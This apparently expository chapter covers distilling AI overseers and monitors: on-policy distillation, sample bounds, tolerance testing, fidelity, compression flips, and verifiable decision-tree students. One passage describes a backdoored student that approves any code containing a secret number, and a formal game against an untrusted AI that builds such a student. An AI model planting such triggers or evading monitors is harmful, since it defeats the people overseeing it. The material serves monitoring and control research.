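### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The teacher does not write out what it would have done. It scores what the student wrote:

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt, sampling each token from its own probabilities, and the training program stores the probability of each token.
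2. The teacher processes the prompt and the reply in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token after everything before it.
3. For each token, the program takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability and subtracts the logarithm of the student's. The difference is the token's reward.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.
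5. The updated student writes new replies, and the cycle starts again.

Averaged over the student's own samples, this reward is minus the reverse KL divergence.

Suppose the student is asked how many eggs are in three boxes of twelve plus four loose ones, and it writes "3 + 12 = 15, 15 + 4 = 19". Here are invented probabilities for some of its tokens.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
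|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| + | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the first plus sign, where the reasoning went wrong. The final answer gets no penalty, because 19 follows from the earlier steps. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), from a company that sells a model-training service, shows the same pattern in a real reply. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misguided steps but not the wrong answer at the end.

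Ordinary reinforcement learning would give this reply one reward, for the wrong answer, with no indication of where the mistake was. On-policy distillation gives a reward for every token, so a 5,000-token solution gets 5,000 rewards instead of one. The teacher can also score an unfinished reply, so training can use short pieces of long solutions. However, the token rewards measure only how likely the teacher would have been to write the same tokens, while the single reward in reinforcement learning comes from checking the answer.

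The method also leaves each token's effect on later tokens out of its reward. Crediting a token with all the rewards that follow would match the objective more closely. But the worst-case variance of the updates would then grow with the fourth power of the reply's length instead of the square, according to the blogger jianyuh's summary of *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

### Gains in score and computation

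The best-known figures come from experiments by Qwen, the team behind Alibaba's language models, and from a later attempt by Thinking Machines Lab to replicate Qwen's result. Both teams report scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students.

| Who ran it | Training | AIME score | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Copying the teacher's solutions | 55.0% | Not reported |
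| Qwen | Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 GPU hours |
| Qwen | Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 GPU hours |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Copying on 400,000 prompts | 60% | 1.2 × 10²¹ operations |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The same, then on-policy distillation | 70% | 1.7 × 10²⁰ more operations |

The lab's student was Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 8 billion parameters. It gained its ten points in about 150 training steps. The lab estimated that reaching 70% by copying alone would take about 2 million prompts. On-policy distillation needed about a ninth as much computation as copying would if the teacher's solutions already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Nobody ran the 2-million-prompt version, so both ratios depend on extrapolating a trend. They also include the computation for a teacher with 32 billion parameters, although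 the lab used one with 8 billion because it worked slightly better. The test has only 30 problems, so ten percentage points is three problems.

Thinking Machines Lab also compared this method directly with reinforcement learning. It trained one copy of the base model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy. The student reached its teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation. This figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which had to find a good strategy by trial and error before the student could copy it. In another run, the student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher on the whole test.

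The lab also used the method to restore a model's ability to follow instructions after further training had weakened it. Qwen3-8B initially answered 18% of questions about the company's internal documents and scored 85% on a test of following instructions. After training on a mixture of the documents and ordinary chat, it answered 36% of the questions, but its instruction-following score fell to 79%. The lab then distilled from the original model on ordinary chat prompts, which raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the share of questions answered to 41%. The same method might restore safety training that later training has weakened, though the lab did not test this.

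### Which teachers work

A teacher with better scores may still not improve the student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers on the 1.5-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The first teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, scored slightly higher than the first teacher but produced no improvement in the student.

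They then used the model improved by reinforcement learning as the student. When the teacher was the same model from before reinforcement learning, the student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. The 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's score to the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than the student had before distillation. On-policy distillation moves the student towards the teacher's way of working, and if the student already has a better one, training overwrites it.

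Li, Zuo and colleagues concluded that for on-policy distillation to succeed, the teacher must have learned something that the student's earlier training did not include, and the two models must reason in similar ways. They measured similarity as the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens at each position. In successful runs the overlap rose from about 72% to over 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. When the models were too different at the start, training the student on the teacher's written solutions before on-policy distillation helped.

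The failed teacher could tell correct replies from incorrect ones about as well as the successful teacher. Li, Zuo and colleagues averaged each teacher's token rewards over whole replies, then compared the averages for random pairs of one correct and one incorrect reply. The failed teacher scored the correct reply higher 75% of the time, and the successful teacher did so 73% of the time. They suspect that the failed teacher's signals at different tokens partly cancelled out, but they did not test this directly. For oversight, this result means that a judge's accuracy on finished work is a poor guide to how well a student will learn from its scores.

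*OPD Support in Miles*, published in July 2026 by the open-source AI research group LMSYS, describes a run that fits these conditions closely. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B trained by reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems with much shorter reasoning. The student was the same model before that training, and it received no reward for correct answers. Its replies shrank from about 18,600 tokens to mostly between 5,500 and 6,700, and its score on held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, compared with 88.7% for the teacher. LMSYS chose to transfer brevity because the student was already so good at the problems that distilling skill had produced little visible change. The result comes from one run on one kind of task, with a teacher trained from the student itself.

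### Flawed and unfamiliar work

The teacher scores each token given everything the student wrote before it. If the student has made a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how it would continue from that mistake, and it may not correct it. In the egg example, the teacher gives "15" a high probability after "3 + 12 =".

In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such cases dominate. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 904 competition problems that the student failed at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight configurations they counted, even though the student's KL divergence from the teacher kept shrinking. A developer who watched only the KL divergence would have thought training was going well. Showing the student a worked solution raised its accuracy on similar problems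 by 26.9 points, so the problems were not simply beyond it.

The evidence for a decline is weaker than eight out of eight suggests. Several of the comparisons share the same 30 test problems, and the untrained student's score on them varied between 40.0% and 46.7%. Three repeats of one configuration changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0 points. The same training program raised a smaller student's accuracy from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 easier problems, so the program was not simply broken. But the two tests differed in student, model family and problem difficulty, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

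Long replies cause similar trouble. Li, Zuo and colleagues cut off students' solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's own, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when they limited replies to about 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, which an agent's work on a real project can easily exceed, training became unstable late in the run. At 15,000, the instability started at the ends of replies and spread towards the beginning.

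In extreme cases the teacher rewards nonsense. If a student gets stuck repeating "Wait", the teacher may give a high probability to yet another "Wait", as jianyuh reports from *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*. A low reverse KL always means that the teacher gives the student's behaviour a high probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab called the measure "unhackable", but that behaviour can still be useless repetition. The proposed fix compares the two models' probabilities across the teacher's most likely tokens, instead of scoring only the token that the student picked, and stops the student from sampling very unlikely tokens. It raised one mathematics score from 80.0 to 82.0. Li, Zuo and colleagues, using different models, found that comparing more tokens made little difference.

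### When the teacher is an overseer

A person cannot supply a probability for each of several thousand tokens, so a human overseer would have to teach as in DAgger, by looking at the points the student reaches and saying what should happen next. In the code-review example, the original records show a competent reviewer and an assistant going about the job sensibly, but the student's attempts would include misread functions and tests that check nothing. The reviewer would have to work out what to do from there, which would sometimes mean throwing away the last twenty steps. Even someone who is very good at reviewing code from scratch can be poor at this.

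Before training begins, the company could adapt the cut-off experiment to decide which steps to buy labels for. It could give reviewers some of the student's unfinished investigations, stopped at different points, and see how much better the reviewers finish them than the student does. If the reviewers do no better on investigations stopped after forty or more steps, labels beyond that point are probably not worth buying.

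The other difficulty is the number of judgements. Thinking Machines Lab's main run used about 77,000 prompts with four attempts at each, or roughly 308,000 in total. At the $10 per judgement assumed earlier, a human teacher would cost about $3.1 million and give far less information per attempt than a model that scores every token. The kart needed only about 15,000 labels, but steering a kart is a much simpler task. The overseer also can't judge all the attempts in one batch, because each round needs attempts from a student trained on the previous round.

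DAgger has an advantage here because a label for what to do in a situation stays valid as the student changes. A grade for one attempt becomes less useful once the student stops making the mistake in that attempt. It would probably be most efficient to train on fixed records first and save the overseer's time for a few later rounds on the student's own attempts. Li, Zuo and colleagues got better results with that order when the teacher was a model.

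## How close the copy must be, and how to check it

However a developer trains a student, it will differ from its teacher on some inputs. The developer therefore has to choose a tolerance, the largest disagreement acceptable for a given use. The developer also has to specify the inputs it covers, because the rate of disagreement depends on them. For example, a developer can test for "no more than 1% disagreement on the requests customers send in a normal week".

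### PAC-distillation

Boix-Adserà's definition of a copy's error covers both the disagreement and the inputs. With f as the teacher, g as the student, and D as the distribution of inputs, meaning how likely each input is to turn up, it is

error(g) = P[g(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn at random from D

The tolerance ε is the largest error allowed in the student, and δ is the largest allowed chance that a training method exceeds it, for instance because it drew an unrepresentative sample of inputs. A method succeeds if, for every teacher in some class of models and every distribution D, it produces a student with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Boix-Adserà calls this PAC-distillation, after PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Valiant defined in 1984.

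In PAC-learning, the method gets only sample inputs and their correct answers. In PAC-distillation, it gets the whole teacher, including the weights, and samples from the distribution D, but not D itself. PAC-distillation therefore fits cases where the teacher is a model. A human reviewer can answer more questions for $10 each but can't provide weights.

The main theorem covers cases where perfect distillation is possible, meaning that some method can reach any tolerance above zero, however small. The number of samples that is then enough is

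n = ln(1/δ) / ε, rounded up

For a tolerance of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, n is 300. The size of the teacher and student makes no difference.

The proof shows how weak this guarantee is in practice. It puts all possible inputs in a list. If perfect distillation is possible, then for any initial stretch of the list, some student matches the teacher on all of it. The method draws n samples, finds the shortest initial stretch that contains them all, and picks a student that matches the teacher there. This student can be wrong only on inputs further down the list. If those inputs made up more than ε of the distribution, the chance that all n samples missed them would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than δ.

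But the proof gives no practical way to find the matching student. Trying every possible setting of a billion weights is infeasible, and Boix-Adserà says the theorem supplies no efficient algorithm. When the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a language model with a limit on input length, perfect distillation is possible only if the class of students contains an exact copy of every teacher. The theorem then requires no samples, so the only difficulty left is the computation needed to find that copy.

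The theorem also doesn't apply when no student in the class can match the teacher. In Boix-Adserà's extreme example, there is one possible input, to which the teacher answers 0 and the only available student answers 1. The error is 100% however many samples the developer collects. A small student of a large model usually has a milder version of this problem. Its developer can still aim for an error within ε of the lowest that any student in the class could achieve, which is called agnostic distillation, but this can require far more data. Boix-Adserà constructs a case with 2m possible inputs in which any method needs at least m/(20,000ε²) samples. With ε at 1%, that is at least a quarter of all possible inputs. He designed this case to be as hard as possible, and real ones may be much easier, but a developer with a small student can't count on 300 samples being enough.

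### How many tests a tolerance needs

Checking a finished student is simpler than guaranteeing a training method. The developer draws new inputs from D, runs both models and counts the disagreements. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring 0.99ⁿ down to 5%:

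n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

So 299 tests without a disagreement are enough. The same calculation gives the other rows below, with the $10 human judgement assumed earlier.

| Rate of disagreement to rule out | Tests without a disagreement | Cost with a human teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | $290 |
| 1% | 299 | $2,990 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $29,950 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About $30 million |

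The number of tests is roughly three divided by the rate. A student can still pass with one disagreement, but the number of tests for the 1% row then rises from 299 to 473. If the teacher is a model, even the last row may be practical. At the speed Llama Guard labelled 97,000 prompts, labelling 3 million would take about ten days on the same graphics card.

The arithmetic holds only if the developer settled on the final version of the student before testing it and did not train it on the test inputs. Suppose a developer tests twenty students, each of which disagrees with the teacher 1% of the time, and keeps any that passes. If their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The tests must also be independent, so 299 messages from the same conversation don't count as 299 tests. For a student that works in steps, one test is a whole run with the student in control,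 because its errors can compound.

A low overall rate can also hide the disagreements that matter most. If the teacher blocks one request in a thousand and the student allows everything, the two disagree on only 0.1% of requests, and the student has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests. An overseer therefore needs a separate tolerance for the requests that the teacher would block. To find 299 of these in ordinary traffic, the developer would have to put about 299,000 requests to the teacher, which would cost about $3 million at human prices. False alarms are much cheaper to check, since the teacher needs to judge only the requests that the student flags.

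Some of the disagreement may come from the teacher's inconsistency. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measured such inconsistency in two decision-making models. Quantizing them to 4 bits changed 139 decisions in one and 136 in the other, while restarting the 4-bit versions changed up to 20 decisions in the first and 22 in the second. A developer should therefore run the teacher twice on the same inputs before setting a tolerance. If the teacher is a human reviewer who reverses 5% of their verdicts on a second look, even an excellent student is very unlikely to score perfectly on 299 tests, and the developer would need to compare the student with the verdict the reviewer usually gives.

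### When the inputs change

A low disagreement rate on one distribution of requests does not guarantee a low rate on another. Suppose a student disagrees with its teacher on 1% of this month's requests. Next month, 5% of requests are of a new kind on which the two always disagree. The overall rate rises to almost 6%, though neither model has changed. An attacker who finds one request on which the student fails can send it repeatedly, so the student's failure rate on the attacker's requests is 100%.

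In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) measured the effect of new inputs on Laya, a model with 421 million parameters. Laya reads a text, a question and several named options, and gives a probability for each option, much as a monitor would. They made smaller versions of Laya and counted how often each version's choice differed from the original's, both on 1,221 synthetic items of the kinds Laya had trained on and on 800 unfamiliar questions from public tests.

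| Change to the model | Choices changed, familiar items | Choices changed, unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored in 16 bits instead of 32 | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Weights rounded to 6 bits | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| 6 layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 12 layers deleted | 44% | 62% |
| 12 layers deleted, then distillation from the original | 9% | 45% |

A developer who set a tolerance of 1% and tested only familiar items would have accepted the version with six layers deleted, even though it was nine times over the limit on unfamiliar items. Distillation repaired most of the damage from deleting twelve layers, but only on items similar to those used in training.

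Laya scored close to chance on the public questions. Many of its choices there were probably near-ties that any small change could reverse, so a more capable teacher might show a smaller difference. The study also covers only a handful of models, mostly of one design. But in all 35 configurations that Khan and Tiwari compared, the share of choices that changed was at least as large on the unfamiliar items as on the familiar ones.

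One precaution is to keep testing the student after it goes into use. At $10 each, 299 fresh judgements a week would cost about $155,000 a year. This testing would catch a broad shift in ordinary requests fairly quickly, but probably not a rare attack.

### Average closeness and worst-case safety

Random tests measure how close the student is to its teacher on average, but some uses need a guarantee for the worst input. Suppose a student that reviews code gives the same verdicts as its teacher, except that it approves any code with a certain twelve-digit number in a comment. Someone who knows the number could get any code approved, but if a random code change has a one in a trillion chance of containing the number, 3 million random tests have only about a three in a million chance of revealing the problem.

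A fault like this could be deliberate if the student comes from an AI system that may be hostile. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, posted online in 2025, treats the problem as a formal game. The teacher is a function that a person can consult but not inspect, such as the judgement of a human or of a trusted human working with AI. An untrusted AI builds the student. A wrong answer on one of the possible inputs would be catastrophic, and the person doesn't know which input it is. Before the student is used, the person can examine its weights, question the teacher and talk to the untrusted AI. Afterwards the teacher is no longer available, and the person must accept or flag each of the student's answers.

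The person wins by meeting two conditions. If the student gives the wrong answer on the catastrophic input, the person must flag that input. If the student is a true copy and the AI has been honest, the person may flag only a small share of inputs, since a system that flags everything is useless. The person has limited time to compute, while the AI has no limit.

The post proves that the person can win with high probability if the teacher belongs to a known class of functions with reasonably short descriptions. The strategy has four steps:

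1. The person puts randomly chosen questions to the teacher and records the answers.
2. These answers define a set of candidates, namely all functions in the class that would have given the same answers. With enough questions, every candidate matches the teacher on nearly all inputs.
3. For each new input, the AI must prove that most of the candidates give the same answer as the student. A method by Goldwasser and Sipser lets the person check a claim about the size of a huge set without counting it.
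4. If the AI can't prove this, or cheats in any part of the process, the person flags the input.

If someone has tampered with the student's answer on the catastrophic input, few candidates will agree with that answer, so the AI has no valid proof to offer.

The strategy is far from practical, as the post acknowledges. The AI must search an astronomical number of candidate functions and supply a proof for every input while the student is in use. The setup also has only one catastrophic input, chosen at random. A hostile AI that could choose the input could look for one of the rare cases where the candidates disagree with the teacher. The teacher may also not have a short description, as the strategy assumes it does. The post suggests that "act acceptably" may be simple enough to describe even if human values are very complicated, but it offers no evidence. The theorem does show that random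 questions can help protect against a single bad input if the class of possible teachers is limited and something else does the enormous computation.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Developers usually report a student's accuracy, which is how often its answers are right, rather than its fidelity, which is how closely they match the teacher's. Two monitors that each give the right verdict, allow or block, on 90% of requests could agree with each other on 80% to 100% of them, depending on how many of their mistakes they share.

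Fidelity lets an overseer apply evidence about the teacher to the student. Suppose a long audit finds that the teacher misses 5% of harmful requests, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 2% of harmful requests. The student then misses at most 7%. An overseer can check this agreement even without knowing the right answers.

High fidelity is hard to achieve. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes produced a student that agreed with it on 86% of new images. When the teacher was a single network and the student had the same design, agreement stayed below 80%, even with many extra training images. On a smaller training set, that student was more accurate than its teacher,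 so it could not have been an exact copy.

Even these figures overstate how much the students had learned from their own teachers, because two good classifiers agree on many images where both are right. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled other students from an unrelated teacher and compared them with the original teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. A developer can run the same check on a monitor before attributing its fidelity to distillation.

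A student with the teacher's design could hold an exact copy, so limited capacity can't explain the result. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the problem to training, which failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training images. With a smaller network, agreement on these images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. They then started students from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students still got stuck when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the blend, but they reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. Ordinary training could therefore find the copy only from a starting point close to the teacher's weights. PAC-distillation theory doesn't account for this difficulty. On an easier task, recognising handwritten digits with a small network, students reached 99% agreement.

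Work on other models has found similar gaps. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fidelity was below 100% in every case, although students with higher fidelity gained more from distillation when data was scarce. In language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between how well students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers, so a good test score is poor evidence that a student is a close copy.

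Distillation usually brings a student closer to its teacher than training without one. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of classifiers for particle physics, found that distillation lowered the KL divergence between teacher and student in all 30 pairs tested, by more than half on average. The students also picked up some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that in a tiny language model trained on Shakespeare, however, the gains in agreement were mostly on the teacher's wrong predictions. If a distilled overseer behaved like that, its gains in fidelity would come mainly from learning the teacher's errors. Where the correct answers are known, the developer should measure agreement separately on cases the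 teacher gets right and cases it gets wrong.

For some monitors, fidelity limits how useful the student can be. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trained students to read a question and predict how much a language model's answers would vary, as a way to detect invented facts. The more closely a student's ranking of the questions matched the teacher's, the better it detected invented facts. In the worst cases, including one based on Qwen3-4B, the two rankings were almost unrelated and detection was poor.

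### Answers that flip under compression

Compressing a model's weights, rather than distilling it into another model, often barely changes its accuracy but still changes many of its answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantized versions of themselves on seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, while up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise these figures by another 20% to 40%.

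The flips nearly cancel out because a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an average margin of 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. Quantization shifts the probabilities slightly, so it is more likely to change an answer when the margin is small. One 4-bit method changed about 5% of this model's right answers and about 13% of its wrong ones.

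Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The copy gets about 30 of those wrong. It also changes about 52 of the original's wrong answers, and if half of those changes are to the right option, it gains 26 correct answers. Accuracy falls only from 60% to 59.6%, but the two models give different answers to about 82 questions.

If a company approved a monitor after months of testing and 82 in every thousand verdicts have since changed, it is now running a different monitor, though that many changes may not matter in a model for answering quiz questions. Harder tasks also tend to have more flips. With one 4-bit method, Dutta and colleagues found flip rates of 8% to 16% on MMLU but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physical reasoning. An overseer's difficult cases are probably more like MMLU.

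More recent work has looked for a measure that predicts the number of flips. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of tokens on which a copy's top choice changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. KL divergence predicted these changes less reliably. When Felicio compared pairs of compressed models tested on different texts, the model with the lower KL divergence had more changes in 11% of cases, while the model with the lower total variation had more in only 1%.

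The rule holds only on average. For example, the teacher and half-trained student in the first table of probabilities have a total variation of 0.27 but the same top verdict. How well the rule holds also depends on the kind of compression. Khan and Tiwari found that, for Laya, total variation tracked flips well when they rounded the weights but not when they deleted layers. A developer who can run both models should count the changed verdicts directly.

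Probabilities can also go wrong while the verdicts stay the same. When Khan and Tiwari deleted six of Laya's layers, fewer than 1% of its choices on familiar items changed, but its calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right, rose from 5.9% to 39.2%. An operator who referred the least certain cases to a person would have relied on unreliable numbers. A single temperature, chosen without labels, reduced the error to 3.6%. Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found a similar change in models that answer questions about pictures. Quantizing to 4 bits changed only 265 of 9,000 answers, but it could shift the underlying scores towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one.

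When Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights to 4 bits, the choices that changed tended to be those with smaller margins in the original model. In random pairs of one changed and one unchanged choice, the changed one had the smaller original margin 91% of the time. If the compressed model's own margins are similarly informative, an operator could send its closest calls to the original and recover many of the verdicts lost to compression. This method would miss any case in which the compressed model is confident and wrong.

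### Students simple enough to verify

A proof can sometimes cover every possible input, which tests can't. Proofs about large neural networks are usually impractical, so another approach is to distil the network into a model that is easy to analyse, and the standard choice is a decision tree. The tree consists of simple questions, such as "is the ball left of the paddle?", and each answer leads to another question or to a final decision. Each question or final decision is called a node.

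Finding a small tree that matches a network is hard in general. If the method can only run the network and look at its answers, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Boix-Adserà gets around this by looking inside the network, under an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose the network has learned to behave exactly like some tree. Each path from the top of that tree corresponds to a combination of conditions, such as "x₁ is true and x₇ is false". The hypothesis is that a weighted sum of the network's internal activations gives the truth value of each such combination:

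w · φ(x) = 1 if all the conditions hold, and 0 otherwise

Here φ(x) is the list of activations on input x, and w is a list of weights that are not too large. The method starts with single conditions and tests whether a weighted sum of the activations can reproduce each one. It keeps those that pass, adds one more condition to each, and tests again. Only a limited number of combinations can pass, so the search stays manageable. The method then assembles the combinations that passed into the tree that agrees with the network most often. When all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only as a power of the tree's size and the other quantities involved. For other distributions, it can also double with each extra level of depth.

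Boix-Adserà tested this on networks trained to imitate random trees with 100 true-or-false inputs. For trees two to four levels deep, a wide enough search recovered all fifteen trees to within rounding. At five levels, it recovered four out of five, and the fifth extracted tree agreed with its network on 97% of inputs. The search had to test only about 0.02% of the possible combinations. But these networks had learned small trees because their training data came from small trees. Nothing suggests that a language model's judgement of a code change contains such a tree, and the theorem guarantees nothing if it doesn't.

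Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, went further and proved things about the trees they extracted. Their method, VIPER, starts with a neural network that plays a game or controls a machine. It trains a tree with DAgger, but gives more weight to the situations where a bad move would do the most harm:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward from situation s onwards if the network plays. Q(s, a) is the total if the player first makes move a and the network then takes over. When every move leads to much the same result, the weight is close to zero and the tree has little need to match the network there. This keeps the trees small. A tree that plays Atari Pong perfectly needed 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with plain DAgger.

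The clearest proof concerns a simplified Pong in which a ball bounces around a box and the player must stop it from hitting the floor. VIPER extracted a tree with only 31 nodes that scored perfectly in 50 games. By the arithmetic above, 50 perfect games rule out only a failure rate of about 6% or more. To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues needed to show that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the box, it returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies from the new position. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, so the claim reduces to a large set of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 can check whether any starting position violates them.

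Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case by hand and added a node at the top of the tree that chose a safer move in that situation. Z3 then proved that no starting position leads to a loss. Making the paddle slightly longer also fixed the problem. Each check took under five seconds.

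Proofs about the original networks were much slower and not always possible. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how far a situation could change before the player's move changed. This took less than three seconds for the tree in each of five situations. For a network, a specialised tool called Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

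### Verifying the copy instead of the original

A proof about the tree proves nothing about the network. In the Pong example, the network didn't have the tree's fault at the edge of the screen, and Bastani and colleagues note that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. Even if the two agree at a very high rate, there could still be a rare situation in which the tree is safe and the network isn't.

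The answer is to deploy the tree instead of the network, so that the proof covers the system in use. Fidelity also matters less then, because the network was only a means of finding a good tree. If the tree plays well and provably never loses, it doesn't matter how often its moves differ from the network's.

This reply works well for simplified Pong but is harder to apply elsewhere. The proof needs an exact description of the world, which Bastani and colleagues had for the simplified game but not for Atari Pong. For the Atari version, they could prove only that small changes in the situation would not affect the tree's move. The Atari tree also receives the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers. If another neural network had to extract those numbers from the screen, the proof would not cover its mistakes.

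A proof also covers only the property someone thought to state. In another experiment, VIPER's tree earned a perfect score at balancing a pole on a moving cart, but neither the tree nor its teacher was stable in the engineer's sense of settling back to the target position. Bastani and colleagues had to switch to a conventional controller as the teacher to get a tree they could prove stable.

Trees also grow quickly as tasks get harder. For a simulated running robot, the extracted tree had 9,757 nodes and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). A computer can check a tree of that size, but a person can't follow it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of VIPER's deeper trees. Some of the size may be avoidable, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023)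 shows that VIPER doesn't always find the best trade-off between size and performance.

The hardest part for an overseer is probably stating the property. "The ball never touches the floor" translates easily into inequalities, but nobody knows how to write "this code change contains no hidden flaw" in that form. In the code-review example, a tree could handle the narrower rules, such as sending a person every change that touches password storage or opens a network connection. The company could prove that no such change skips human review, assuming the program that detects these features is correct. The rest of the reviewer's judgement would still need a neural network, which the company would have to check with tests.

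## Training an overseer from scarce human feedback

A neural network that takes over a reviewer's judgement has to learn it from examples, which people produce slowly. The usual solution is to have a person compare some pairs of outputs and train a model, called a reward model, to predict the person's choices. The reward model can then score millions of outputs that nobody will read. In distillation terms, the person is the teacher, and the reward model is a student trained only on the person's choices. Developers mostly use the scores to train another model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

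### From comparisons to scores

The reward model gives each output a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the softmax with two options. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a reviewer prefers A is 73%. The loss is again cross-entropy, so it is 0.31 if the reviewer picks A and 1.31 if the reviewer picks B.

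Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore train a reward model to rank outputs, but not to determine whether an output is acceptable. A monitor that has to allow or block outputs also needs a threshold, and setting one requires some labels that mark individual outputs as acceptable or unacceptable.

### The 2017 experiments

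In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a small number of human comparisons to train policies that controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. While a policy practised, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour and picked the better clip, called them equal or declined to compare them. The researchers trained a reward model on all the answers so far, and trained the policy on the reward model's scores.

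They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, a mistake on an easy comparison would distort training. If the two clips' scores differ by 10 and the person picks the worse one, the loss is 10 without the assumption. With it, the predicted probability of that choice can't fall below 5%, so the loss is at most 3.

On eight robotics tasks, training on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. The policy beat ordinary reinforcement learning at one driving game but never got past the first level of Qbert. Labelling took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task, and people saw less than 1% of the policy's behaviour.

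In the best-known result, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, although nobody had written a reward function for backflips. It learned from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in under an hour.

These judgements were cheap because anyone can see within seconds whether a robot has fallen over. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent each. At the $10 per careful judgement assumed earlier, the same number of labels would cost $50,000. An overseer for difficult work therefore has to learn more from each label.

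### Choosing what to ask

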